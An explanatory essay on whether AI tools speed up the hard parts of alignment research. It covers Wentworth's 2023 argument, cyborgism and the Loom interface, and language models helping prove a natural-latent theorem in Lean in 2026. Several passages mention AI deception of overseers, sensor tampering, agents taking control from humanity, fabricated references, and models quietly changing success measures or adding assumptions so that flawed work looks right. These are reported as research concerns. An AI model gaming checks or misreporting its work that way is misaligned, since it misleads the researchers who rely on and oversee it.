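# Do weak AI tools speed up the hard parts of alignment research?

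## What did Wentworth argue, and what are the hard parts?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what people intend. This is difficult partly because developers don't write out the rules that a large language model follows. They choose a score, such as how well the model predicts text or how highly people rate its answers, and adjust the model repeatedly until it scores well. The resulting model may do what they wanted, or it may do something else that scores just as highly. While a system is weak, people can usually notice this by checking its work, but that gets harder as systems become more capable. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a paper on whether weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones, starts from the problem that human oversight is no longer enough once AI surpasses human abilities.

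Some alignment research is like ordinary engineering, where researchers train models and run experiments. Some is closer to mathematics or philosophy, and this part especially is preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on its basic questions, concepts and methods.

AI systems can summarise papers, write code and attempt proofs, so people proposed early on that they be used for alignment research. Charlie Steiner's short essay *Take 2* (December 2022) names Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and a group called Accelerating Alignment among the idea's recent proponents. Cyborgism, a plan for people to steer language models closely in their research, followed in early 2023. One commenter on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) said weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant part of their optimism, and thought that getting good research out of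 early AI mattered about as much as doing the research directly.

In March 2023 John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works mostly on theory, answered this line of thought in a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. He claimed that most of the people who meant to build AI tools for alignment would speed up steps that do not limit progress. There are three separate questions here: whether a tool makes some step of research faster, whether that step holds up the rest, and whether AI can choose what to work on. Wentworth's post is mostly about the second. A tool can make one step much faster while doing almost nothing about the step that holds up the rest.

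Wentworth used "weak tool" to mean something like Google search, which helps a researcher who still does most of the essential thinking.

### The hard parts

Wentworth defines the hard parts as the alignment problems that are difficult even to state precisely, that researchers can't solve by seeing what goes wrong and adjusting, and that someone must solve if strong AI is to be safe. He dismisses tricks that fail under "a few bits of optimization pressure". Each bit here halves the field of options, so picking the best of eight plans applies three bits, and picking the best of a million applies about twenty. A safety test that catches every unsafe plan among eight may still pass an unsafe plan picked as the best of a million.

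Wentworth assumes, without arguing for it in his post, that tools which help only with weak AI systems are irrelevant to the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes a blunt case for focusing on strong AI. It argues that the world can't choose to solve only the safe, weak problems, and that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. If people could survive early failures and learn from them, iteration would solve more of the problem and the hard parts would shrink.

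He lists seven or so such problems, and two of them show well enough what he has in mind.

One hard part is getting what we measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning will make people better at getting whatever they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, developers might train an AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Christiano granted in the comments that this would probably keep the AI from killing anyone, since killings look bad on video. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because by then the problems would be too complicated for viewers to follow. Carl Shulman, another researcher, raised a cruder version from Christiano's earlier writing, in which an AI's goal is to have its sensors show good things. The AI can improve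 the world or take control of what reaches the sensors, and the second is much easier because a camera feed is subject to far fewer constraints than the world is. Christiano replied that developers would probably avoid the crude version for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that even a weaker AI could spot and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually.

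Iteration helps little with that kind of failure, because the developers would be judging each attempt by a measurement that no longer reflects what they care about.

Wentworth described the other, deeper problem in an earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he called it the primary conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. An AI might try to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that seldom makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few of the pictures do show mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to be hidden.

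One fix is to tell the AI to go by what the person really values, whatever the person sees, but it is hard to specify what that is. Wentworth explains the difficulty with a simplified human, an agent that has a model of the world and acts to maximise its expected utility. Its utility is u(X), where X stands for the things it cares about. Almost everything in X is inferred rather than sensed directly, including trees, cars, other people and whether those people are happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. The agent never observes u(X), so it acts on E[u(X)], an estimate that it computes inside its own model. An AI can raise this estimate by managing the evidence, as in the case of the hidden genocide. To raise u(X) itself, the AI must first find out what X corresponds to in reality, or in the AI's own and perhaps very different model of reality. There may be no answer, as when someone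 values the happiness of ghosts. People can also care about things they never get to observe, such as whether a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily.

Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not solve this problem. People lack the processing power to foresee what the actions would lead to, and their models of the world may be too inaccurate to predict it anyway. Some actions may not fit into those models at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a shorter restatement, concludes that human feedback about which world is better cannot be enough by itself. Wentworth did not think the problem was hopeless. The concept of a tree, for example, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with quite different ideas could recognise it. He wanted a general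 account of when a concept refers to something in the world and what it refers to. It is hard to see what experiment would provide that account, at least until someone defines "refers to" mathematically.

The rest of his list needs only a gloss:

- the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new domains and its good behaviour does not;
- deception, in which a system behaves well because it expects people to be checking;
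- fully updated deference, the worry that an AI which accepts correction because it is unsure what people want will stop accepting it once it has learned all it can from them;
- value drift under self-modification, where a system that rewrites itself ends up with other goals;
- ontology identification, a close relative of the pointers problem: finding where the things in a human's picture of the world appear in an AI's.

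Joe Carlsmith has since made a similar distinction. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth, since he thinks a great deal of the first kind could help people automate the second safely.

### Why tool-builders would miss the bottleneck

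Wentworth argues that a tool for alignment research has to help with the hard parts. He thinks most people who set out to build one have approximately no experience working on those parts. So they do not know which step is the bottleneck, the one that limits the pace of the whole, and they build something for a different step. As far as he can tell, people often turn to tool-building to avoid the hard problems. His only evidence for this is the people he knows, but the argument does not depend on it, because inexperienced people would build the wrong tools whatever the reason for their inexperience.

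Wentworth argues mainly by analogy to a startup that makes products for biologists in the wetlab, a laboratory where people handle cells and chemicals. He guesses that if none of the founders has done much wetlab research, they are about ten times less likely to build something highly useful, even if they interview biologists and watch them work. If they skip those user studies too, he puts the drop at a factor of a hundred to a thousand. For example, if one experienced team in ten would succeed, then one inexperienced team in a hundred would, and without user studies, between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand would.

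He presents these as guesses. The comparison may even understate the alignment tool-builder's difficulty in one respect. A biologist can usually tell within weeks whether a new instrument is saving time, but someone working on the pointers problem may not know for years whether a line of thought was any good, and so has less to tell an interviewer.

Wentworth then imagines four tool-builders offering him a product. He orders them by how well they understand what is slowing him down, and turns down all four, though he gives the second some thanks.

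The first has wrapped a language model in an interface that produces random ideas. Wentworth answers that alignment researchers already have plenty of random ideas, and he points to the mathematics of searching large spaces. Suppose a workable approach has to get twenty independent yes-or-no choices right. A random proposal then succeeds about once in a million tries, and every further choice halves the odds. Researchers make progress by knowing which constraints rule out most of the space, and more proposals don't give them that knowledge.

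The second has built a coding environment. Wentworth calls this one useful and promises to try it. But coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment is worth running takes weeks to months.

The third offers a theorem prover, a program that finds or checks mathematical proofs. Wentworth sometimes finds these useful, but most of his work goes into operationalization, which means finding the mathematical definition or measurement that should stand for a vague concept. Claude Shannon's definition of information is a famous success of this kind. Wentworth can use a theorem prover to learn that a proposed definition won't let him prove what he hoped to, but not how close he was, which he would need to know to improve the next attempt.

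The fourth tool-builder has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on selected examples) to produce operationalizations, which is the right step to work on. Wentworth looks at a few samples and finds them completely ad hoc. He concludes that whoever put the training examples together had no idea what a robust operationalization looks like. This case matters most for his argument because the other three tool-builders could have fixed their plans by asking him where his time goes, while the fourth already knew that but couldn't tell a good definition from a bad one. Wentworth thinks people learn to tell the difference mainly by doing the work, since those who can do it cannot easily explain how.

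### How much could a tool gain?

Wentworth writes that AI tools could in principle bring fairly large gains in alignment research. He calls a doubling of research productivity plausible and puts the optimistic end at five to ten times, which he says would be a pretty big deal. His complaint is about who is building the tools. He also thinks that as long as the essential thinking has to go through a person, that person's pace will limit the gains. Google search, for example, helped researchers everywhere but did not make research a hundred times more productive.

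These figures apply only to the rate-limiting steps of research on hard problems, a condition readers tend to drop. Wentworth expects a five- or tenfold gain in general writing or coding speed to be easier to get, but he does not think writing or coding limits progress on the core problems.

Some arithmetic shows how much this condition matters. If a step takes up a share p of the total time, and a tool makes that step s times faster, then

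overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher needs 30 days to choose an experiment and 2 days to code it. These numbers are invented, but they fall within the ranges Wentworth gives for himself. Coding takes 2 of the 32 days, so p = 0.0625, and even a tool that makes coding instantaneous (infinite s) speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1/0.9375, or about 1.07.

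| Change | Choosing | Coding | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 2 days | 32 days | 1x |
| Coding becomes free | 30 days | 0 days | 30 days | 1.07x |
| Choosing takes half as long | 15 days | 2 days | 17 days | 1.9x |
| Choosing becomes ten times faster | 3 days | 2 days | 5 days | 6.4x |

The third row corresponds to the gain Wentworth finds plausible, and the last to the top of his optimistic range. By then coding makes up two fifths of what remains, so a better coding environment would start to matter a good deal.

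The result depends somewhat on the invented numbers. If choosing takes two weeks and coding takes five days, which also fits Wentworth's description, cutting coding time to zero gives a speedup of about 1.36x. Wentworth was also describing his own work as a theorist in 2023. Someone who trains models all day would have a larger p for coding, and Wentworth reported in August 2026 that language models had begun to speed up his work. The pattern also appears outside alignment. In *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) estimated that language models made him two to five times more productive at typing code, which he called a small portion of his job. If that portion were a fifth, a fivefold gain on it would make him about 1.19x as productive overall.

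The formula also assumes that the mix of steps stays fixed, so it may understate how much the tools help. Instead of deliberating for a month over which experiment to run, a researcher who can code one in an hour might try six rough versions and learn from the results which question was worth asking. Faster coding would then reduce the time spent choosing, too. This is easy to imagine for problems where an experiment gives a quick and informative answer, and much harder to imagine for the pointers problem.

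### What he advised instead

Wentworth's main advice to people who want to build tools is to first do the research they want to speed up. Once they have made any progress, they will have a first-hand idea of what produces it, and can then perhaps turn to tools. People without that experience can sometimes rely on a cofounder who has it, but an occasional adviser isn't enough. Such cofounders were scarce. He estimated that the number of people who had spent more than a couple of years on the hard central problems was in the low dozens at most.

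He also describes a more ambitious route, which is to study how preparadigmatic science works, find the bottlenecks that recur across young fields, and build tools for those. He says people who take this route should first do research in such a field, preferably several. He compares the difficulty to that of reliably producing perhaps a thousand new researchers on the level of Nobel laureates from before the Second World War. He expects that a five- to tenfold gain in core alignment research would involve most of the same subproblems. In both cases someone has to notice the skills that make the best researchers good, most of which those researchers have never put into words, and describe them well enough for others to learn. He thought that Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, was asking the right kind of questions about this but underestimating how hard it would be. A commenter on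 a later LessWrong post, *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts the Economy More Than ASI*, is more pessimistic. The commenter argues that building tools that greatly speed up this sort of research itself requires new conceptual insights, so probably nobody will build them, and that the gain from language models will be closer to 1.5 to 2 times than ten.

The first tool Wentworth would try to build would show on a screen what expert researchers keep track of in their heads. He had spent about two years training people to do research, and had noticed that many of the skills that mattered involved this kind of tracking. Experts picture a concrete example while they work through some mathematics, follow what an imagined reader would be thinking at each sentence they write, or keep hold of which constraints matter most in a complicated problem. Other people can't see them doing this, though experts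 can often explain it once somebody thinks to ask. The tool might, for instance, keep a worked example next to the equations and change it as they change. That would free working memory and let colleagues see what the researcher has in mind. He thought this guess was probably wrong in many ways, and would have started with a prototype for one person or a handful, changing it quickly according to whether those people got more done.

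## What do cyborgism and the post's critics answer?

A few weeks before Wentworth's post, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) had also complained, in *Cyborgism*, that people were automating the wrong parts of alignment research. They rejected the usual plan for AI research assistants and proposed another way of working with language models. They share several of Wentworth's doubts, but they think a skilled user can draw new thinking out of a model, while Wentworth does not think researchers lack ideas.

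### Cyborgism

People who want to automate research usually list the steps of human research and ask which ones a machine could take over. Kees and janus compare this to the first cars, whose designers kept the carriage and replaced the horse with an engine. They were writing about base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model makes a poor assistant because it doesn't pursue a goal, becomes incoherent over a long document, and has no information about the present situation beyond the prompt. Its output also varies wildly between attempts.

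Developers can train these flaws away, but Kees and janus think alignment researchers shouldn't help. The same flaws separate a language model from an autonomous agent, which picks its own actions to reach its goals. Kees and janus expect such agents to take control from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They also expect the repaired assistant to be useful only briefly, because a dangerous agent would probably be close by the time the assistant could change research much. The extra training also narrows what a user can get from the model. They point out that ChatGPT plays one limited character who answers questions in much the same way each time.

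Cyborgism's proponents would rather leave the model as it is and let a person supply the goals. A model that changes course after a small edit to the prompt can follow any line of thought, and one that keeps no memory of earlier attempts can start a problem afresh, which people find hard. Variance also helps, because a researcher can throw away bad answers and cares only about the best ones, whereas a company selling a chatbot has to improve its worst. If one passage in fifty is worth keeping, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one good passage.

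Loom, an interface that janus built, suits this kind of use. The model writes several continuations of a text, and Loom stores them as branches of a tree. The user drops the bad branches, picks one to continue from, and can return to any earlier point to branch again, so they can steer a long text while writing very little of it. Seeing many continuations of the same prompt should also teach users how the model behaves. The plan for speeding up alignment is to build more tools like Loom and train alignment researchers to use them.

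In an appendix, janus describes their own use of GPT-3, which began in 2020 with a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. They wrote a program that ran many games in parallel to compare up to a dozen continuations at once, and later built Loom. At each branching point they generate fewer than five continuations on average, though sometimes a hundred, and they usually branch again within a paragraph. Their largest tree of continuations is about 10,000 pages long. They have used the method to look for new ways of framing alignment, to draft posts from outlines and to stage dialogues with simulated researchers. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator had an idea, GPT had already produced it days or months before.

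janus writes that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak. It helped indirectly, since hours of daily use taught janus how language models behave, including why it helps to have them reason step by step. janus wrote about step-by-step reasoning in 2020, well before most people noticed it. janus found the base GPT-3 models not quite good enough to be very useful for formalizing ideas. Formalization is a large part of the step where Wentworth says he does most of his work, so cyborgism's most experienced user had little success to report on Wentworth's bottleneck. But janus expected the next models to do better.

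### Does steering help with the search?

In the earlier example of twenty yes-or-no choices, a random proposal got them all right about once in a million tries. Suppose someone uses Loom to build the proposal from ten passages, each settling two of the choices, and regenerates each passage until both are right. That takes four tries per passage on average, or forty passages in all, which one person could get through in an afternoon.

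But this only works if the user can tell, passage by passage, that the last two choices were right. If the user finds out only at the end, branching doesn't help. So Loom is about as useful as its user is good at judging half-finished ideas. janus learned the method in fiction, where a reader can judge a paragraph at once. Hardly anyone can do that on the pointers problem, because it takes knowing which constraints an idea must meet, and Wentworth thinks researchers need more of that knowledge.

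Kees and janus admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, that speeding up what researchers already do would help only so much, and that builders who lose touch with their users may waste all their time on useless tools. The last point is close to Wentworth's view. They mainly hope for kinds of thinking that nobody can do yet, which is hard to assess in advance.

Some readers of *Cyborgism* thought the human would limit how much research could speed up. One applied Amdahl's law, under which research can at most double in speed if a model takes over half the work, and can speed up at most tenfold if it takes over 90%. Another would have been very surprised by a gain of even 50%. Others doubted that the human would be in charge. Kees and janus write that only the person steers, but the model determines which branches the person can choose from, so one reader argued that some of the steering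 happens inside the model. Kees and janus acknowledge the risk and would like a formal account of agency to guard against it, but nobody had one.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Loom, Pantheon or the training programmes that included cyborgism made anyone's alignment research faster or better. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), by ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees, mentions work on cyborgism at that year's AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two programmes for people entering the field. *Pantheon Interface* (2024), by Nicholas Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, presents a program that reverses the usual roles by having the AI prompt the person. The user types thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons respond with comments and questions. One early user looked at the daemons' working and felt that many of the discarded questions were better than the ones that appeared, which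 is at least some support for letting people do the selecting. Kuil's *Autostructures*, an announcement from a later project that LessWrong files under cyborgism, reports a dozen volunteers and ten interface prototypes in 2025.

### What readers of Wentworth's post objected to

One reader defended the idea generator that Wentworth had turned down, arguing that people tend to keep thinking in the same direction and that a few loosely related sentences from a model might redirect them. The arithmetic doesn't rule out this use, because the text doesn't have to contain the solution and the person still does all the choosing. The reader didn't expect a massive boost, and warned that someone who took the text too seriously might come to prefer ideas that merely sound right.

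Another reader called Wentworth "basically wrong". The reader argued that nobody knows which ideas will turn out best in a preparadigmatic field, so alignment might need stranger ones. When asked for really unique business ideas, ChatGPT had produced only slightly wacky versions of existing ones, but the reader said a crude program that combined random words might do better. Wentworth replied that he would welcome a researcher with an entirely new research programme if and only if that person understood the constraints, and that the overwhelming majority of random ideas satisfy none of the known constraints. The reader withdrew the phrase "basically wrong", and Wentworth accepted that GPT failed to produce even new bad ideas.

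A comment about existing mathematics seems more damaging to his case. To find the right operationalization, a researcher has to know what mathematics offers, and this commenter's bottleneck was building a mental map of the whole subject, which takes many years. The commenter's example was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complicated for its hypotheses to describe fully. As the commenter recalled, its developers had worked out a good deal of mathematics that already existed under the name of imprecise probability. Someone else replied that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment needs is already in the literature and that a tool that could find it would be very useful.

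Such a tool would work on the step that Wentworth himself calls the bottleneck. It also wouldn't need much taste, because a researcher can look up a suggested theorem and often see fairly soon whether it fits. But models at the time made things up. Abram Demski reported in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that Claude and GPT-4 usually produced plausible but fictitious references when asked for papers on a very niche topic.

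One commenter also disputed Wentworth's tenfold penalty for inexperienced founders, guessing that founders without relevant experience are only 30 to 80% less likely to succeed. If 10% of experienced teams would succeed, then 2 to 7% of inexperienced teams would succeed by the commenter's guess, and 1% by Wentworth's. The commenter pointed to products such as Google Scholar, Excel and coding assistants, which serve so many fields that their makers can't have known each one well.

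The same list is discouraging for tool-builders, however. The commenter doubted that anything on it had come close to tripling the speed of research, and put even Google Scholar and mathematical software at perhaps 1.3 to 2 times. One way to test a claim of a threefold speedup is to ask whether you would rather work nine hours without the tool or three hours with it. The commenter conceded that the list held only what came to mind and probably missed tools specific to one field. Wentworth was writing about those field-specific tools, so the list is better evidence of how large a gain to expect than of who can build them.

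One tool-builder agreed with most of the post. After releasing a dataset of alignment texts, this person took six months away from tools to gain research experience and decided that was not enough. The builder planned to keep doing research while building tools, so that the tools would always have at least one user. Wentworth's objection hardly applies to this approach, which is close to what he advised. The builder wanted to speed up research at least tenfold, the top of Wentworth's optimistic range, or else to help produce some specific breakthroughs.

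One reader disagreed with the advice to do research first. They would rather learn what progress looks like from an experienced researcher's write-up than spend five years forming private intuitions, and they asked how anyone could know which order is better when the field has no standard measure of progress. The question is fair, but without such a measure, the tool-builders can't show that their tools help either.

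### Getting research out of early AI

Jan Leike's case for AI help does not depend on any particular tool. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he argued that people might be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution, but that it would be enough to build an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Carlsmith later took up the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, partly because human researchers are slow and scarce and the work may have to go very fast.

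The commenter who ranked this goal beside doing alignment research directly also gave reasons to keep doing the research. AI systems may become dangerous before they are good at alignment. Some work has to happen in sequence, so early results make larger efforts possible later. The problem may be insoluble, which people would want to know in advance. Above all, people who are good at alignment are more likely to know what to look for when they train an AI to do it. The commenter thought the best argument for doing the research oneself might be that it is a great way to learn how to automate it. Wentworth gives tool-builders nearly the same advice, but the commenter is much more hopeful about the result.

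Commenters then debated whether people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it. One argued that an AI that learns to write proposals reviewers like also learns to write proposals that fool them. Another illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of those would work, a promising proposal picked at random works with probability 2^−100, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising doesn't improve those odds.

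An opponent answered that this counting argument applies equally to human proposals and leaves out the reviewer's skill. In mathematics and physics, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, and alignment seemed to fall somewhere in the middle. The reply was that those fields have robust definitions to judge by and alignment does not yet. Human authors can also examine the reasoning that led them to a proposal, while an AI might present reasoning it never followed. Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, and hoped that AI assistants would help reviewers find the flaws.

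By July 2023 Leike was one of the two leaders of OpenAI's new Superalignment team. According to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Wentworth thought a tool could help only so much while a person had to do the essential thinking, and the team in effect answered him by planning to leave much less of that thinking to people.

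### Who else gets faster?

Kees and janus oppose that answer, but they also worry about their own plan. A method that speeds up alignment research may do as much for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. They call this dual use, and it is their greatest fear about how cyborgism could go wrong. They expect any tool to serve both kinds of research by default, although a tool might favour one because capabilities research proceeds more by trial and error, while alignment research is wordier and more philosophical. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box, and keeping the code private if that fails. They admit that the better the tools work, the less well these barriers will probably hold. People will also be tempted to record how a skilled user steers the model and train an AI to do the steering, which would produce the kind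 of agent that cyborgism set out to avoid.

Demski thought that ordinary language models already had the wrong balance, helping more with programming than with technical safety research. When they wrote junk code, Demski could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked. On mathematical and philosophical safety research, they produced "garbage". They agreed with everything, summarised Demski's points back and usually reasoned badly when they reasoned at all. The difference was puzzling because both tasks involve turning ordinary language into something formal. Demski suspected that the philosophy was harder and that models had seen less of it in training. Feedback probably matters too, since a programmer can run the code and see it fail, while a bad definition may look fine for months. Demski had run no systematic experiments and had mostly used versions of Claude older than Claude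 3. Language models also help beginners more than experts, so the difference might partly reflect Demski being better at safety research than at programming.

Demski proposed making it a safety priority that models, including publicly available ones, help safety research more than capabilities research. Safety researchers would work in pairs or teams with engineers, who would build tools for them and revise the tools after each trial. This would give the engineers the close contact with experience that Wentworth asks for. Demski added that the researchers must have some approach to alignment other than making language models useful to alignment researchers, because otherwise the project would have no research of its own to speed up.

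Like Kees and janus, Demski wanted a collaborator rather than a servant. Demski's brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and it immediately returned a list of generic advice. It would have done better to ask what kind of game he meant. Demski also imagined a tool for correcting a model in detail. The user would highlight a bad passage, choose or write a correction, and preview how it would change the model's other answers before accepting it.

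A commenter asked whether people who plan data centres or study reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, would also like such a collaborator. They surely would, because a model that asks good questions about a half-formed idea is useful in any field. So if Demski's tools favoured safety at all, it would mostly be through the specialist knowledge that alignment researchers had put into them.

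## What happened when researchers used the tools?

In 2024 Wentworth and his research partner, David Lorell, were trying language models on their own work and getting little help. Several people thought the two were bad at using them. When a model was failing at some code, they asked one of these people to show them a better way. He concluded that their coding problems were quite a bit more complicated than his own daily work, and that the models were probably worse at them. Demski did find models useful for code that year, but the example in *LLMs for Alignment Research* involves languages and libraries that Demski didn't know well.

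In 2025 Wentworth wrote that people who used language models heavily seemed to be "mostly moving backwards" while he stayed in place. He had once felt the same about smartphones and thought he had been right. His tentative explanation was that heavy users lose touch with reality, like the head of a large organisation whose flunkies present only what they think the boss wants to see.

In March 2026, Wentworth still reported little benefit from AI when he answered the LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are. Wentworth said that Lorell tried to hand something to a model at least once a day. He said the models worked best as a better Google search, finding a known fact that bore on the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was conceptually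 simple but technically dense. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

By August his view had changed. He wrote that in the past four months or so, language models had begun to speed up every part of the pair's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now wrote all the code for his interpretability experiments, which look inside a trained model to find out how it works. But he called its interpretations of the results and its suggestions for next steps "still mostly useless".

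A commenter asked whether the code was any good, and had found that models did well on simple programs and one-off scripts, but that anyone building something larger had to keep correcting the models' bad choices. Wentworth said this matched his experience. He runs a long series of fairly separate experiments that produce graphs and tables, and he thinks he can usually tell from those when the code is wrong. Another commenter warned that newer models are better at making a wrong output look right, for example by quietly changing how they measure success.

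A developer in the same discussion used Anthropic's Claude Fable on a web page that displays chat transcripts. Fable introduced or reintroduced about four bugs that appeared only when events happened in an unlucky order. It could fix each bug once the developer explained how to trigger it, but the developer estimated that finding the trigger was about 90% of the mental work. If so, even instant fixes would make debugging only about 1.11 times as fast.

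Wentworth's gain is probably larger than the 7% in the earlier example, where coding took 2 days out of 32. He had spent the preceding months mostly on experiments, so code was a bigger part of his work than it had been in 2023. He also says the help was enough to change what he and Lorell do, not just how they do it, and a calculation based only on coding time doesn't include that change.

For some people, the bottleneck may have been coding and other execution. A commenter on *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts the Economy More Than ASI* had been saving rough ideas for alignment projects until a model could help carry them out. The commenter had tried each new Claude and Gemini model since Claude 3 Opus, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the first that began to help, though still with lots of errors. If the ideas are good, someone with many untried ones gains more from a tool that codes quickly than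 someone who needs weeks to think of one experiment.

When a reader reminded Wentworth of his 2025 remark, he didn't take it back. He said he had eventually bought a smartphone but used it almost only for maps and messages. Language models had similarly narrow uses, which now included substantial numerical code and some proofs. He still avoided any use in which the model seemed to be thinking with him or for him. Another commenter thought that models were already doing good work in some fields in 2025, so their heavy users had not necessarily been going backwards.

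### What is a natural latent?

The proofs came from Wentworth and Lorell's main theoretical project. As the pointers problem showed, most of the things people care about are latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. Wentworth wanted to know when two minds with different evidence and models of the world would arrive at the same latent variable. He and Lorell proposed natural latents as an answer.

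One reader explained natural latents using the example of a bathroom, where the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about the mirror by looking at your skin. And once you have looked at either the mirror or your skin, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the other. A variable that meets these conditions is a natural latent of the two observations.

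For two observations X and Y and a latent Λ, the conditions are

- mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) ≈ 0
- redundancy: I(Λ;X|Y) ≈ 0 and I(Λ;Y|X) ≈ 0.

Here I(A;B|C) is the amount of information, in bits, that A and B still share for someone who already knows C.

In the example, you still don't know the exact temperature after looking at both the mirror and your skin, so this natural latent is called stochastic. A deterministic natural latent must satisfy a stricter form of redundancy, H(Λ|X) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|Y) ≈ 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty. This means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In the bathroom, the deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader pointed out that this works only if goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures as the fog.

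Stochastic latents are awkward to work with because they can include any amount of irrelevant information. If you attach an unrelated coin flip to the temperature, the pair still meets all the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists that fits nearly as well. This is easy to show when the conditions hold exactly, but in real data they hold only approximately.

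The theorem that Lorell eventually proved says that there is a fixed number C, the same for every pair of observations with finitely many possible values, such that some deterministic function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

for every latent Λ. The size of C matters in practice. Suppose the errors of a stochastic latent add up to 0.001 bits. If C is 7, some deterministic latent has errors of at most 0.007 bits. If C is 1771, the guarantee is only 1.77 bits, which is worthless for two yes-or-no observations, since they never share more than one bit in the first place.

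### A proof, a flaw and another proof

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof of the conjecture. They were "bottlenecked pretty hard" on it and spent most of the next four months working on it themselves. They then published a proof with a constant of 9 and closed the bounty. They expected basically all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. They planned to largely abandon the stochastic definition and to rewrite an earlier paper, since the theorem would remove its weakest parts.

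People could follow this proof and learn from it. It seemed to show that the best stochastic latents of a certain kind behave just as they do in the exact case, which surprised and pleased its authors. But Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid intermediate step, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair.

In the summer of 2026 Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. In August he announced a proof, with C = 1771, of a slightly stronger statement than he had originally aimed to prove. He declined to write the argument out in prose because it was too ugly. Wentworth hadn't looked at it, and hoped others would simplify it a lot in the following weeks.

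Readers immediately began working on the constant C, most of them with language models. Claude Fable got it down to 698, and further Lean proofs brought it to 517, then 96, and finally below 7, in a version that combined the work of several people. Others looked for cases that force C to be large. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.838, but readers found cases that needed 1.948, then 1.96, and then more than 2. So the best possible constant lies between 2 and 7.

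These models still needed a lot of help. Before Lorell's announcement, one reader had spent about two weeks, alongside other work, prompting Fable to prove the same thing, and another week pushing it to write the result in Lean. Fable found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up because they couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

Lean matters here because unchecked proofs by language models are becoming harder to judge. Demski wrote in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that Claude 3.5 was the first model whose bad proofs briefly fooled Demski, and that the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1 took even longer to find. Lean finds such holes automatically, but it doesn't check whether the statement it verified is the one somebody meant to prove.

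This gap caused some trouble. One commenter, who had seen models add assumptions to make their job easier, had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. A little extra code then adapted Lorell's proof to that version, so nobody had to trust a model about what it had proved. A contributor extended the theorem to any number of observations, mostly with GPT-5.6, and noticed only after publishing that the proof covered the wrong kind of latent. The contributor had meant latents that you can recover from any single observation, but the proof covered those that you can recover from all the observations but one. The contributor later proved the intended version too.

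The other bounty was about redunds, variables that you can work out, at least approximately, from each observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured that there is always a maximal deterministic redund, roughly one that captures everything the others do. They offered $500 for a proof and part of that for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar conjectures. Grisha Pochuev found a counterexample in 2026, again relying heavily on language models and Lean. Wentworth found it readable and valued it at $300. Pochuev called it a small example of how these tools can help independent researchers contribute to mathematics.

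### Was the proof the bottleneck?

In a 2023 post, Wentworth said that a theorem prover would be of limited use to him because most of his work went into finding the right definitions. Two years later, he and Lorell spent four months stuck on a proof. They said the proof was the step that limited their progress, and they eventually got past it using a language model with a proof checker. The 2023 post was therefore wrong about at least this stretch of his work.

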